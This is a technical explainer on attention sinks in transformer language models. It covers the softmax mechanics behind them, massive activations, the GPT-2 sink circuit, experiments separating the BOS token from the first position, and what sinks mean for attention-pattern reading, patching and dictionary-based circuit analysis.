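# Attention sinks on the first token and how to handle them in circuit analysis

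## What an attention sink is and why circuit analysis meets it

An attention sink is a position in a language model's input that receives a large share of attention from many of the model's attention heads, regardless of which token is there. In most transformers, it is the first position. A later full stop, newline or separator token sometimes also acts as a sink, and is then called a delimiter sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a mismatch between how much attention these tokens receive and how little information they carry. Researchers studying how a model produces its output encounter the sink early, because attention is one of the first things they inspect and the sink takes up much of it.

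### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Many tokenizers also put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text. The model turns each token into a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It uses the final vector at each position to predict the next token. Each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. What one layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

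Each layer normally has a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, and an attention block, which moves information between positions. The attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, and their outputs are added together. Each head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, the head takes the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at each position *j*. The attention score $s_{ij}$ is this dot product, which most models divide by the square root of the head's dimension. A causal mask excludes every position after *i*, because a model being trained to predict the next token must not have access to it. Every position can therefore attend to the first token, but the first position can attend only to itself.

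The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The head then adds the following vector to the residual stream at position *i*, where $v_j$ is the value at position *j* and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix:

$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

As Elhage and colleagues point out, a head thus has two separable parts. Queries and keys determine where it attends, while values and the output matrix determine what it writes given that attention. An analyst can save the attention weights from one run, hold them fixed, and study the second part alone. For a sink at position *s*, the first part gives the sink weight $a_{is}$, the share of the head's attention from position *i* that goes to the sink. The second part gives the sink vector $W_O v_s$, which the head would write if it attended only to the sink.

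### Why the weights have to go somewhere

For each query, the weights $a_{ij}$ sum to one over all visible positions, because the summed numerators equal the denominator. No weight can be exactly zero, since the exponential of a finite score is positive. Lowering every score by 10 doesn't change the weights, because the factor $e^{-10}$ cancels. A head must therefore distribute a total attention of one even when nothing in the text is relevant to it.

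Suppose a query can attend to 100 keys. The sink scores 6, one token that matches what the head responds to scores 3, and the other 98 score 0. The exponentials are about 403 for the sink, 20 for the match and 1 for each of the rest, for a total of 521.5. The sink's attention weight is therefore 403/521.5, or 0.77, and the match's is 0.04. If the match scores 8 instead and the other scores stay the same, its exponential rises to 2,981 and its weight to 0.86, while the sink's weight falls to 0.12.

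| Case | Sink | Matching token | 98 other tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match scores 3 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Match scores 8 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Match scores 3, no sink present | – | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The sink's score is 6 in both of the first two cases. This score acts as a threshold, so a token must score around 6 or more to take a substantial share of the head's attention. Without the sink, the same weak match gets more than four times the weight, and the 98 irrelevant tokens together contribute most of the head's output.

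Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues found and named in small models with two attention layers, show this behaviour. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the predicted probability of the token it attends to. If the current token has not occurred earlier, the head attends to the first token and, in their description, does nothing. This is usually called a no-op, meaning that the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Whether attending to a sink is always a no-op is disputed. The literature review in *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work that supports this reading and work that holds that the sink encodes global information.

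### How the sink got its name

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, trace the pattern to 2019 papers that called it "null attention" or, in the model BERT, a "no-op". The term "attention sink" comes from Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. A model that generates text keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache, and in a long conversation the cache outgrows the memory. When Xiao, Tian and colleagues kept only the most recent tokens to save memory, the models broke down as soon as the first tokens dropped out of the cache.

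Xiao and colleagues measured the damage as perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among five equally likely tokens. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when its cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens. When the cache held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, the same total size, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with newlines gave 5.60, so the meaning of the tokens hardly mattered as long as the cache kept some tokens from the start. StreamingLLM, their method for unlimited text, therefore keeps four initial tokens permanently and drops the oldest of the others as new ones arrive. It kept perplexity stable over as many as four million tokens.

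They explain this by the softmax denominator. If the sink supplies most of the sum, removing it inflates every other weight at once, as in the last row of the table above, and later layers receive inputs unlike any from training. The severity varied considerably between models. With no initial tokens in a cache of 2,048, Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 12.12 to 17.90, while MPT-7B's rose from about 15 to 460. The number of initial tokens needed also varied. One was enough for Falcon-7B and MPT-7B, but Llama-2-7B, with a cache of 4,096, still improved from 11.88 with one to 9.59 with four. Xiao and colleagues attribute the need for several to training data without a consistent first token, so that no single token could serve as the only sink.

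In the same experiments, the model still predicts well when the program discards the cache and recomputes all keys and values from the recent tokens alone, although the original opening of the text is gone. Presumably the first token of the shortened text then becomes the sink. The model depends on having a first position that it has processed as a first position, and any text supplies one. The paper reporting these experiments attributes the sink's position to the causal mask, because every later token can attend to the first one, which makes it the easiest place for training to put surplus attention. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that no single mechanism explains how models build all sinks.

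### How much attention goes there

Barbero and colleagues report that in a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B, the largest member of a family of models from Meta, goes to the BOS token. In their detailed measurement, which counts heads rather than total attention, 78.29% of the model's 16,128 heads gave the BOS token an average weight above 0.8 over 170 prompts. That count alone implies only that the mean weight on the BOS token exceeds 0.62, which is still most of the model's attention. The share of such heads was 73.49% in the 70B model and 45.97% in the 8B model, so the sink grew with model size within this family.

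Attention sinks are common but not universal. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite figures from *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) for a model with 15 billion parameters. The first token took 46.7% of attention on average over layers, and 83% in one layer. The average fell to 4.8% when each head had a gate, a learned factor that depends on the query and can shrink the head's output towards zero. The gate lets a head write almost nothing without putting its attention on a sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* also reports no attention sink in gated models after training on 3.5 trillion tokens.

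Some recent models use the gate. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, combines it with layers that do not use softmax. Rizwan and colleagues note, however, that the published evaluation of Kimi K3 includes only benchmark scores, with no sink measurements. Gating did not reproduce the published effect in their own test models, which have about one million parameters. An analyst therefore has to measure whether an unfamiliar model has a sink.

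### Massive activations

Sink positions also tend to have a few values in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) defines a massive activation as a value whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer's hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. A short sentence produced roughly 40,000 values in one layer, of which at most four qualified. These lay in the same two coordinates of the vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline.

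In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the same two positions from the layer after these values appear. In LLaMA2-13B, the values occur only at the first token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also occur at delimiters and at some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

Massive activations are the usual route to an attention sink in released models, so looking for enormous values usually finds the sinks. But a model can have sinks without massive activations. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models that differed in how they normalised the residual stream, the step that rescales a vector before it enters a block. In the standard model, 46.0% of heads had a sink and the largest activation was 3,818. Arranging the normalisation differently reduced the largest activation to 92, but 42.0% of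 heads still had a sink. Another version, which passed each coordinate separately through a bounded function, had a largest activation of 153 and sinks in 61.0% of heads. Perplexity was almost the same in all three.

### Where circuit analysis comes in

Circuit analysis tries to find which components inside a model produce a given behaviour and what each of them passes to the next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard example. A head in one layer copies information about each token into the position after it. An induction head in a later layer uses that information to find the token that followed the current one last time. After "Mrs Dursley" has appeared once, the model is more likely to predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs".

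The simplest method is to read attention patterns. The analyst plots a head's weights as a grid, with a row for each query and a column for each key, and infers the head's function from where the weight lies. A sink at the first token appears as a bright stripe down the first column. In the example with 100 keys and a weak match, the plot would show most of the weight on the first token and almost none on the token the head responds to.

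Attention patterns show where a head attends but not whether that affects the model's output, so analysts also intervene. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, replace an internal activation in one run with its value from the other, and measure how the output changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over a dataset. Olsson and colleagues ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times and concluded that induction heads gave small attention-only models almost all of their ability to use earlier context to predict later tokens.

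A third family of methods uses dictionaries, because single coordinates of the residual stream rarely have a clear meaning. A dictionary is a second, smaller network, either a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. The analyst can then draw an attribution graph, which shows the features active on a single prompt and their linear effects on one another. A position with values in the thousands is hard for a dictionary to handle when values around 0.2 are typical at other positions.

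With all of these methods, it is tempting to leave out the sink positions, because the sink fills the plots, its activations are on a very different scale from the rest, and the token there seems unrelated to the behaviour under study. Is it valid to leave them out?

Whether a circuit analysis can leave sinks out depends partly on what leaving them out means. In the example, hiding the sink's column in a plot leaves the weight on the weak match at 0.04, while deleting the sink from the computation raises that weight to 0.17 and changes what the head writes. The head's weight on a sink can also change in response to the text, so having nearly the same contents in every text doesn't by itself make a sink safe to leave out. The example sink's key and value never change, but its weight is 0.77 when the match is weak and 0.12 when the match is strong.

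## How a model builds a sink

In the worked example, the sink had a score of 6 and the same key in every text. Most language models have no parameter reserved for such a score, so training has to produce the sink with the same weights that process every other token. The residual stream at the sink position must contain a component that sets it apart from other positions and hardly depends on the token there. Heads in later layers must also have queries that match the key computed from this component, whatever the text. Researchers have traced both parts in detail in GPT-2 small.

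### The circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. Before the first layer, it adds a learned vector for each position, the position embedding, to the token's own embedding. It also adds a learned constant vector, a bias, to every query and key:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j + b_K$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector at position *i* that enters the attention block. Multiplying out the dot product, and ignoring the division by the square root of the head's dimension, splits the attention score into four terms:

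$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) + (W_Q x_i)\cdot b_K + b_Q\cdot(W_K x_j) + b_Q\cdot b_K$$

The second and fourth terms don't depend on *j*, so they add the same amount to all of a query's scores and cancel in the softmax. The first term compares the contents of two positions. The third term, $\Delta_j = b_Q\cdot(W_K x_j)$, depends only on the key position, so it raises or lowers the score of position *j* by the same amount for every query. If $\Delta$ is 5 higher at the first position than elsewhere, this difference multiplies that position's softmax numerator by about 148 for every query.

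*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* finds that $\Delta$ is far larger at the first position than at any other, across the heads of most layers. To see where the size comes from, write $\Delta_j$ as a sum over the coordinates *d* of the residual stream:

$$\Delta_j = \sum_d (b_Q\cdot W_K[:,d])\; x_j[d]$$

Each coordinate $d$ contributes the product of $b_Q\cdot W_K[:,d]$, which depends only on the head's weights, and the residual stream's value at that coordinate. $\Delta_1$ is large because both factors are large at the same few coordinates.

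The large residual-stream values arise when the first layer's feed-forward block (MLP) transforms the first position embedding, $p_1$. The paper defines the effective positional encoding of position *j* as $\text{MLP}(p_j) + p_j$, which is roughly what the position embedding contributes to the residual stream after that block. At the first position, nearly all coordinates of this encoding are close to zero, but coordinates 138, 378 and 447 each lie more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The other factor, from the query bias and the key matrix, also tends to be much larger at these three coordinates than elsewhere. The key computed from the first effective positional encoding points in roughly the same direction as the query bias in most heads, while the keys of the other positions point away from it.

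The effective positional encoding is a good approximation that treats the position embedding as if it passed through the feed-forward block alone, without the token's embedding. At the first position, its cosine similarity to the position's actual contribution to that block's output is above 0.99. When the comparison includes the first layer's attention and normalisation, the median similarity is 0.76.

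### Testing the GPT-2 circuit

To test this account, *A Mechanistic Account* edits the model while it runs and measures how much of the sink is left. The inputs are 100 natural-language sentences, 100 mathematics problems and 100 programming tasks, each cut to 40 tokens. The sink weight is averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11, for queries in the second half of the input. Early queries are excluded because they can attend to only a few positions, which would inflate the average. If the later queries spread their attention evenly over the positions available to them, the average would be 0.034.

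| Intervention | Average sink weight | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| Replace the first position embedding with the second | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Swap the effective positional encodings of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Swap the raw position embeddings in the same way | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Set the BOS token's embedding to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
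| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Remove all position embeddings | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Set the key-matrix columns of the three coordinates to zero | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Set three random key-matrix columns to zero | 0.563 | 100.0% |

The evidence that the sink depends on position is very strong. Deleting the first token's embedding changes almost nothing, while replacing its position embedding with the second position's removes the sink. The two swaps show that later layers depend on the transformed position signal, not the raw one. Each swap removes the part of the first feed-forward block's output that lies along one position's direction and adds an equally long part along the other's. Swapping the transformed directions reduces the first position's attention weight to 0.035, almost exactly what evenly spread attention would give, while swapping the raw directions leaves the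 sink in place.

The evidence for the other two components is weaker. Without the query bias, $\Delta$ is zero everywhere, yet almost half of the sink weight remains. This remainder presumably comes from the first term of the score, which compares contents, although zeroing the bias in every layer also changes the inputs to later layers. Zeroing the three columns leaves about two thirds of the sink, so the three coordinates can't be the only way the first position attracts attention. The paper acknowledges secondary contributors but doesn't identify them. Skipping all the feed-forward blocks doesn't isolate the effect of the first one, which is the most important according to the paper.

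### Coordinate 447 and a difference over layers

*A Mechanistic Account* discusses a closely related earlier analysis of GPT-2 small, which followed coordinate 447, the largest of the three. This coordinate reaches about 3,000 at the first position. In a test on a single short prompt, increasing it slightly after normalisation raised the sink weight for 99.9% of the combinations of head and query position in layers 4 to 11. Almost all queries in these layers had a positive dot product with the key direction that the coordinate produces.

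The earlier analysis attributes the jump in coordinate 447 to the feed-forward block of layer 2, while *A Mechanistic Account* emphasises the first layer. The two also number layers differently. *A Mechanistic Account* counts from 1, so its "layers 4 to 11" leave out the first three and the last. The earlier analysis appears to count from 0, as much of the software for inspecting models does, which makes its layer 2 the third layer. The disagreement therefore remains after renumbering, with the two blocks two layers apart.

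The accounts agree on the coordinate, on the role of the feed-forward blocks and on how later queries use the result. Their claims about the layer may also be compatible. *A Mechanistic Account* identifies the three coordinates by how far they stand out from the others, which doesn't require values in the thousands. The first block could mark the first position at these coordinates, and the third could then multiply the mark. The swap experiment supports the first step, since editing the first block's output is enough to remove the sink from position 1. However, the paper also reports that later feed-forward blocks process the position signal similarly but more weakly, which fits poorly with most of the growth happening in a later block. Recording coordinate 447 at the first position after every block would show how much each block adds.

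### How other models recognise the first position

None of the GPT-2 components is necessary in general. Llama models have sinks without a query bias or learned position embeddings. They encode position with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Other models have sinks without feed-forward blocks or without position encoding. *A Mechanistic Account* suggests that a residual stream component that is identical at every position could replace the query bias, because the query matrix turns it into a constant part of every query.

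Replacing the position embedding is harder because the model needs another way to recognise the first position. The causal mask provides one by letting the first token attend only to itself. Each head's output there is the token's own value vector passed through the output matrix, while at every later position it is an average over several tokens. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-layer circuit that uses this difference. The feed-forward blocks detect the unmixed vector at the first position and amplify it into a very long vector with a nearly fixed direction.

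Their simplified model shows why averaging makes a difference. Suppose all value vectors have length 1 and share a common direction, with which each has cosine similarity $\alpha$, while the rest of each vector is random. If a head gives them weights $p_0, p_1, \dots$, the expected squared length of the output *c* is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

The first position has a single attention weight of 1, so the expected squared length is 1. For a later query that spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens, the sum of the squared weights is 0.1. With $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, the expected squared length is then 0.55, because averaging preserves the shared part and largely cancels the random parts.

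Peng and colleagues found the expected decline in length in three Llama models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the output of the first attention block has an average length of 0.87 at the first position, 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at token index 64. But the drop from the first position to the second is small, and in Llama-3.2-1B it is only from 1.04 to 1.03. A feed-forward block could hardly tell the first token from the second by length alone, so the direction of the unmixed output probably matters too. Consistent with this, the first position's vector in Llama-3.1-8B points in almost the same direction for every input after two layers, even without a BOS token.

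### Amplification in the feed-forward block

A slight difference in direction becomes a massive activation because of the form of the feed-forward block. In Llama and many other recent models, the block multiplies the normalised vector *h* by two matrices, passes one of the results through a smooth function, multiplies the two results together coordinate by coordinate, and applies a third matrix. Sun and colleagues, who trained the models with different normalisations, found that in Llama 2 7B the smooth function hardly changes its input for the tokens that acquire massive activations. The output is then a quadratic function of the input. For the few coordinates *k* that become massive, it is approximately

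$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2$$

where *s* is a unit vector that these coordinates nearly share, and $\lambda_k$ is very large. Squaring makes the block highly selective. Since normalised vectors have about the same length, a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to *s* produces 100 times the output of a vector with a similarity of 0.05. The shared direction also explains why the same coordinates become massive together, in nearly fixed proportions.

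The first token reaches this direction because its attention output is a fixed linear function of its own vector alone. The token's identity hardly matters. When Sun and colleagues placed every vocabulary token in the first position in seven models, over 98% acquired massive activations in each model. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training.

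The layer that amplifies the first token's vector varies by model. Sun and colleagues locate the amplification in the second layer of Llama 2 7B and the seventh of Qwen3 8B, counting from 1, while in Qwen2.5 7B two layers contribute. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines Qwen3-4B, where the amplification happens at layer 7. Before that layer, the first token's vector is about as long as the others. In layer 7, the normalisation before the feed-forward block enlarges the first token more than the rest, because that token's values are concentrated in coordinates with large learned scaling factors. The feed-forward block then enlarges it much further. Shi and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward block creates the massive activation, while the normalisation controls its size.

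Before the next attention block, normalisation divides the whole vector by its overall size, which a few massive values now dominate. This shrinks everything else at that position to almost nothing, including most of the information about the token. Different tokens with massive activations therefore end up with nearly identical vectors, and so nearly identical keys. Sinks form in the heads where the queries for ordinary text lie closer to this nearly constant key than to the keys of other tokens. In GPT-2, the alignment between the first position's key and the query bias plays the same role.

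### The BOS token and the first position

The accounts so far attribute the sink to position. But many models were always trained with a BOS token at the first position, so they could also have learned to respond to the token itself. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of position and token by swapping the BOS token with the token at position 16 in 100 sequences of 64 tokens from Wikipedia articles. A head counted as having a sink at a position if its average attention weight there exceeded 0.3.

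| Model | Heads with a sink at position 1, BOS in place | At position 1, BOS moved | At position 16, BOS moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.2% | 91.8% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.8% | 88.6% | 43.1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 98.3% | 16.8% | 63.8% |

With the BOS token in its usual place, almost no head had a sink at position 16. After the swap, all three models had sinks at both positions. In Llama-2-7B, the shares of heads with a sink at each position add up to far more than 100%, so at least two thirds of its heads had both. In the Llama models, either the first position or the BOS token is enough to produce a sink, while Mistral's sinks depend mostly on the BOS token.

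Peng and colleagues reached the same division by removing the BOS token. In Llama-3.2-1B, this reduced the share of heads with a sink from 90.3% to 79.5%, but the share was almost unchanged from the third layer on. The BOS embedding thus gives the Llama models a sink in the first two layers, before the position circuit has finished. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the share fell from 87.5% to 1.9%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to training with sliding-window attention, in which each query attends only to the most recent tokens, so later queries in a long text cannot attend to its start. They did not train a model to test this explanation.

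Kiya and colleagues then looked for the property of the first position that produces the sink, using inputs without a BOS token. In the models that had a sink, changing the rotary angle of the first token's key had little effect on it, so models probably don't use RoPE to find the first position. Forcing the token at position 16 to attend only to itself raised the share of heads with a sink there from under 1% to 84.0% in Llama-2-7B, 74.2% in Llama-3.2-3B, 50.9% in Qwen2-7B and 47.0% in Pythia-1B. In Mistral the share rose only from 3.7% to 15.1%. Forcing this self-attention in just the first three layers reproduced at least 90% of the resulting share in every model, while forcing it in the middle or late layers had almost no effect.

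They argue that a token's attention to itself matters only because it keeps the token's value from mixing with others, a condition they call value non-mixing. Inputs made of one repeated token test this, because every position averages identical values. On such inputs, Llama-3.2-3B produced massive activations at all positions. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that the mechanism behind the first-token sink responds to repeated tokens. In Mistral and Pythia, the effect of repeated tokens was weaker and depended on the input, so the evidence for value non-mixing is stronger for Llama and Qwen than for models in general.

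Forcing a token to attend only to itself makes it a sink for the same reason that the causal mask makes the first token one. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports the same result from changing the mask, and reports that increasing the variance of a token's representation also produced sinks at arbitrary positions. According to Peng and colleagues' summary of that work, lengthening the vector alone did not produce a sink. One would expect this if later blocks receive only normalised vectors, because normalisation removes a change in length.

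### How delimiters become sinks

Unlike the first token, a full stop in the middle of a text can attend to everything before it, so the causal mask doesn't keep its value unmixed. Sun and colleagues explain delimiter sinks by the embeddings of full stops and newlines, which point in nearly the same direction as the learned scaling factors in the early normalisation steps. This makes these tokens unusually large after normalisation. In several early heads, the delimiter then attends mostly to itself, so its value stays almost unmixed. Its vector moves towards the amplifying direction *s*, and the feed-forward block that amplifies the first token amplifies the delimiter too.

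This account is plausible, and the experiments with forced self-attention show that its central step can work at any position. It does not explain why, in LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop or newline acquires massive activations, although every full stop has the same embedding. Kiya and colleagues also leave open whether value non-mixing explains sinks that occur naturally in the middle of a text.

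Models also differ in whether they have delimiter sinks. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports that on prose, Llama 2 7B and OLMo use both the BOS token and the first delimiter as sinks, while Llama 3.1 8B uses only the BOS token. It suggests that training turns a token into a sink only if the token almost never has a meaning of its own. A full stop or a newline often has meaning in code, and Llama 3.1 was trained on around 2.6 trillion tokens of code, against at most 0.16 trillion for Llama 2. The paper does not test this explanation.

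Some delimiters attract extra attention without being amplified. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds that tokens at text boundaries receive 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention per occurrence as content tokens. But in the coordinates where massive activations occur, their median magnitude is 0.71, about the same as the 0.73 for content tokens. These boundary tokens are local sinks, far weaker than a first-token sink, and a search for massive activations would not find them.

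### Whether massive activations cause sinks

Shi and colleagues argue that massive activations cause attention sinks. In Qwen3-4B, the sinks consistently appear in the layers after the amplifying one, and the constant key explains why. Masking some coordinates of the first token's vector before it enters the later attention blocks also weakened the sink, though it didn't remove it. However, their attention plots already show a sink in layer 7, whose attention block runs before the feed-forward block that creates the massive activation. They attribute this early sink to a direction that the first token's vector has already acquired by then. If so, the direction can produce at least some of the sink before the large values exist.

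The order in which massive activations and the sink appear hints at a causal link, but it varies. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) compares the layer where the largest value at the BOS position jumps most with the layer where attention to that position jumps most. The jump in value comes two layers earlier in GPT-2, one layer earlier in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. From experiments suppressing these large values, the paper concludes that their causal role depends on the architecture. When Kiya and colleagues moved the BOS token to position 16 in Mistral, the sink there appeared before the massive activations.

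Training models in different ways gives stronger evidence, because it shows whether sinks can exist without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained two variants with altered normalisation, and both kept their sinks without massive activations because each change blocks the usual route. One variant normalises what each block adds to the residual stream, which limits how far values can grow. The other uses a bounded function that treats each coordinate separately, so one huge value can no longer shrink all the others. This second variant still uses the first token as its sink, and Sun and colleagues have not identified how. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes an earlier training change, called V-scale, that also suppressed massive activations while the sinks persisted.

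Their experiments also show that massive activations don't guarantee a sink, even in the standard architecture. When they computed the training loss only at positions from 1,024 to 4,096, so that the model wasn't trained to predict from short contexts, the largest activation rose about tenfold, to 38,470, but the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 13.0%. The share was also lower with smaller heads, at 4.1% when each head had 8 dimensions compared with 46.0% when each had 128, perhaps because a small head has too few dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from the others.

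A small experiment with GPT-2-sized models separates attention sinks from massive activations more directly. After every layer, a different learned vector replaced the residual stream at the BOS token, so the feed-forward blocks no longer had to create a special vector there. The values at that position stayed between about −3 and 3, and later tokens still gave the BOS token substantial attention. The ordinary models trained for comparison became unstable after about 8 billion tokens, possibly because of a bug, so the experiment can't show whether the replacement improves training, but this doesn't affect the finding that a sink formed without large values. However, the learned vectors were still sparse after normalisation, with a few coordinates much larger than the rest, so they could have worked in much the same way as massive activations.

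The evidence favours Sun and colleagues on whether sinks need massive activations. An ordinary sink head needs a key that stays nearly constant and lies apart from the other keys. In most released models, the first token gets such a key through massive activations followed by normalisation, so Shi and colleagues are largely right about the order of events in those models. But in a model trained only on long contexts, an analyst who finds massive activations could wrongly infer strong sinks.

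## What a head does when it attends to the sink

A head's sink weight measures how much of its attention goes to the sink, but not what the head writes. Researchers have proposed that it writes almost nothing, that it adds a constant, or that it keeps positions from mixing too much. Some also think the sink passes on information about the text. Splitting the head's output into the sink's contribution and the contribution from other tokens makes these claims easier to compare.

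### Splitting the head's output

Take a query at position *i* and a sink at position *s*. Separating the sink's term from the others gives

$$o_i = a_{is} W_O v_s + \sum_{j \ne s} a_{ij} W_O v_j$$

The weights in the remaining sum add up to $1 - a_{is}$, and dividing them by this total turns the sum into a weighted average. With *a* for the sink weight, *b* for the sink vector $W_O v_s$ and *c* for the average, the output is

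$$o = a\,b + (1-a)\,c, \qquad c = \sum_{j \ne s} \frac{a_{ij}}{1-a}\, W_O v_j$$

This is exact for any softmax head. The divided weights are the ones the softmax would produce without the sink, so *c* is what the head would write from the other positions alone. In the earlier example with 100 keys, the weak match gives $0.77\,b + 0.23\,c$, and the irrelevant tokens have 83% of the weight in *c*. The strong match gives $0.12\,b + 0.88\,c$, and the match has 97% of the weight in *c*.

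The factor $1-a$ works like a gate on *c*. If $s_{is}$ is the sink's score and *Z* is the sum of the exponentials of all the other scores, then

$$1 - a = \frac{Z}{Z + e^{s_{is}}} = \sigma(\log Z - s_{is})$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The gate opens when the other scores are high enough together to outweigh the sink's. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* finds that the sink's own score can be nearly the same for every query. It appended 128 different tokens to one short text in OLMo-7B, and in layer 24 the last token's scores on the sinks' keys varied far less than its scores on other keys. In such a head, *a* depends almost entirely on how well the query matches the rest of the text.

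If a text has two sinks, each gets its own term, and the output is $a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + (1 - a_1 - a_2)\,c$.

### Why the sink vector is fixed at the BOS token

If every prompt starts with the same BOS token, that token's embedding is always the same. In the first layer, the causal mask lets the token attend only to itself, so each head writes $W_O v_1$ at that position, which depends only on the embedding. The feed-forward block processes each position separately, so the vector that enters the second layer is also the same in every prompt. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the BOS token's key and value in a given head are the same in every prompt. The head's sink vector *b* is therefore a constant of the model, and the prompt can affect the head's output only through *a* and *c*.

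The output also equals $b + (1-a)(c-b)$. The first term is the same at every position of every prompt, so everything that depends on the text is in the second. A change in *a* alone changes what the head writes. When the sink weight falls from 0.77 to 0.12, the head writes 0.65 *b* less, and later layers could respond to that difference even though *b* contains nothing about the prompt.

If the prompts have no BOS token, *b* depends on the first token of the text but on nothing after it. Prompts that start with different tokens can have quite different sink vectors in the early layers, but by the middle of the model, amplification and normalisation have made these vectors nearly identical.

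A delimiter sink can attend to everything before it, so its *b* can hold earlier content. Massive activations limit how much of this content heads can read, because normalisation shrinks the rest of the vector. The content may still be in the residual stream, though, and a late feed-forward block usually cancels the massive activations. Sun and colleagues report in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that this cancellation happens in layer 31 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, which leaves one attention block that can read the delimiter's vector at its ordinary scale. In Llama 3 8B it happens in the last feed-forward block, after all the attention blocks.

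### Attending to the sink as a no-op

Clark and colleagues (2019), whom Barbero and colleagues credit with the no-op reading, suggested that heads in BERT attend to the separator token when their usual function does not apply. BERT has no causal mask, so its separator can collect content from the whole text, and the fixed-BOS argument doesn't apply to it. A head attending to the separator does nothing only if *b* is small or has no effect on later layers.

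In language models, the sink's values are small. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that the first token in LLaMA3-8B has a much longer residual-stream vector than other tokens but much shorter keys and values. They conclude that the sink acts like a key bias that absorbs attention without contributing to the head's output. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* reports the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. It measures values after the output matrix, so its figures describe *b* directly.

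Barbero and colleagues give an example from the first layer of Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the BOS token otherwise. In their example, the BOS token's value vector has the smallest norm and the apostrophe's has the largest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and a very small one otherwise.

Other heads attend mainly to the sink only on some kinds of text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* calls a head dormant when it attends mainly to the sink and adds little, and active when it attends to relevant tokens and adds a lot. In Llama 2 7B, head 25 of layer 16, counting both from 0, is dormant on Wikipedia articles and active on code from GitHub. Setting the head's output to zero considerably worsened the model's predictions on code but hardly affected them on Wikipedia. The paper shows attention patterns for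 only three samples of each kind, but the measured loss supports the same distinction. The paper also reports many other heads that switch with context, often under conditions that are harder to describe.

This head would seem to have no function if an analyst tested it only on encyclopedia text, so analysts shouldn't call a head inactive based on one dataset.

### Why training makes the sink vector small

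*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* also explains how the small values could arise, using a task simple enough to analyse. Each sequence starts with a BOS token and continues with characters drawn from fixed transition probabilities, estimated from Shakespeare's text. After any of three trigger characters, the next character is instead a copy of the one before the trigger. In a model with one layer and one head, the feed-forward block learned to predict the ordinary transitions and the head learned to do the copying. At a trigger, the head attends to the character before it, and at other positions it attends to the BOS token.

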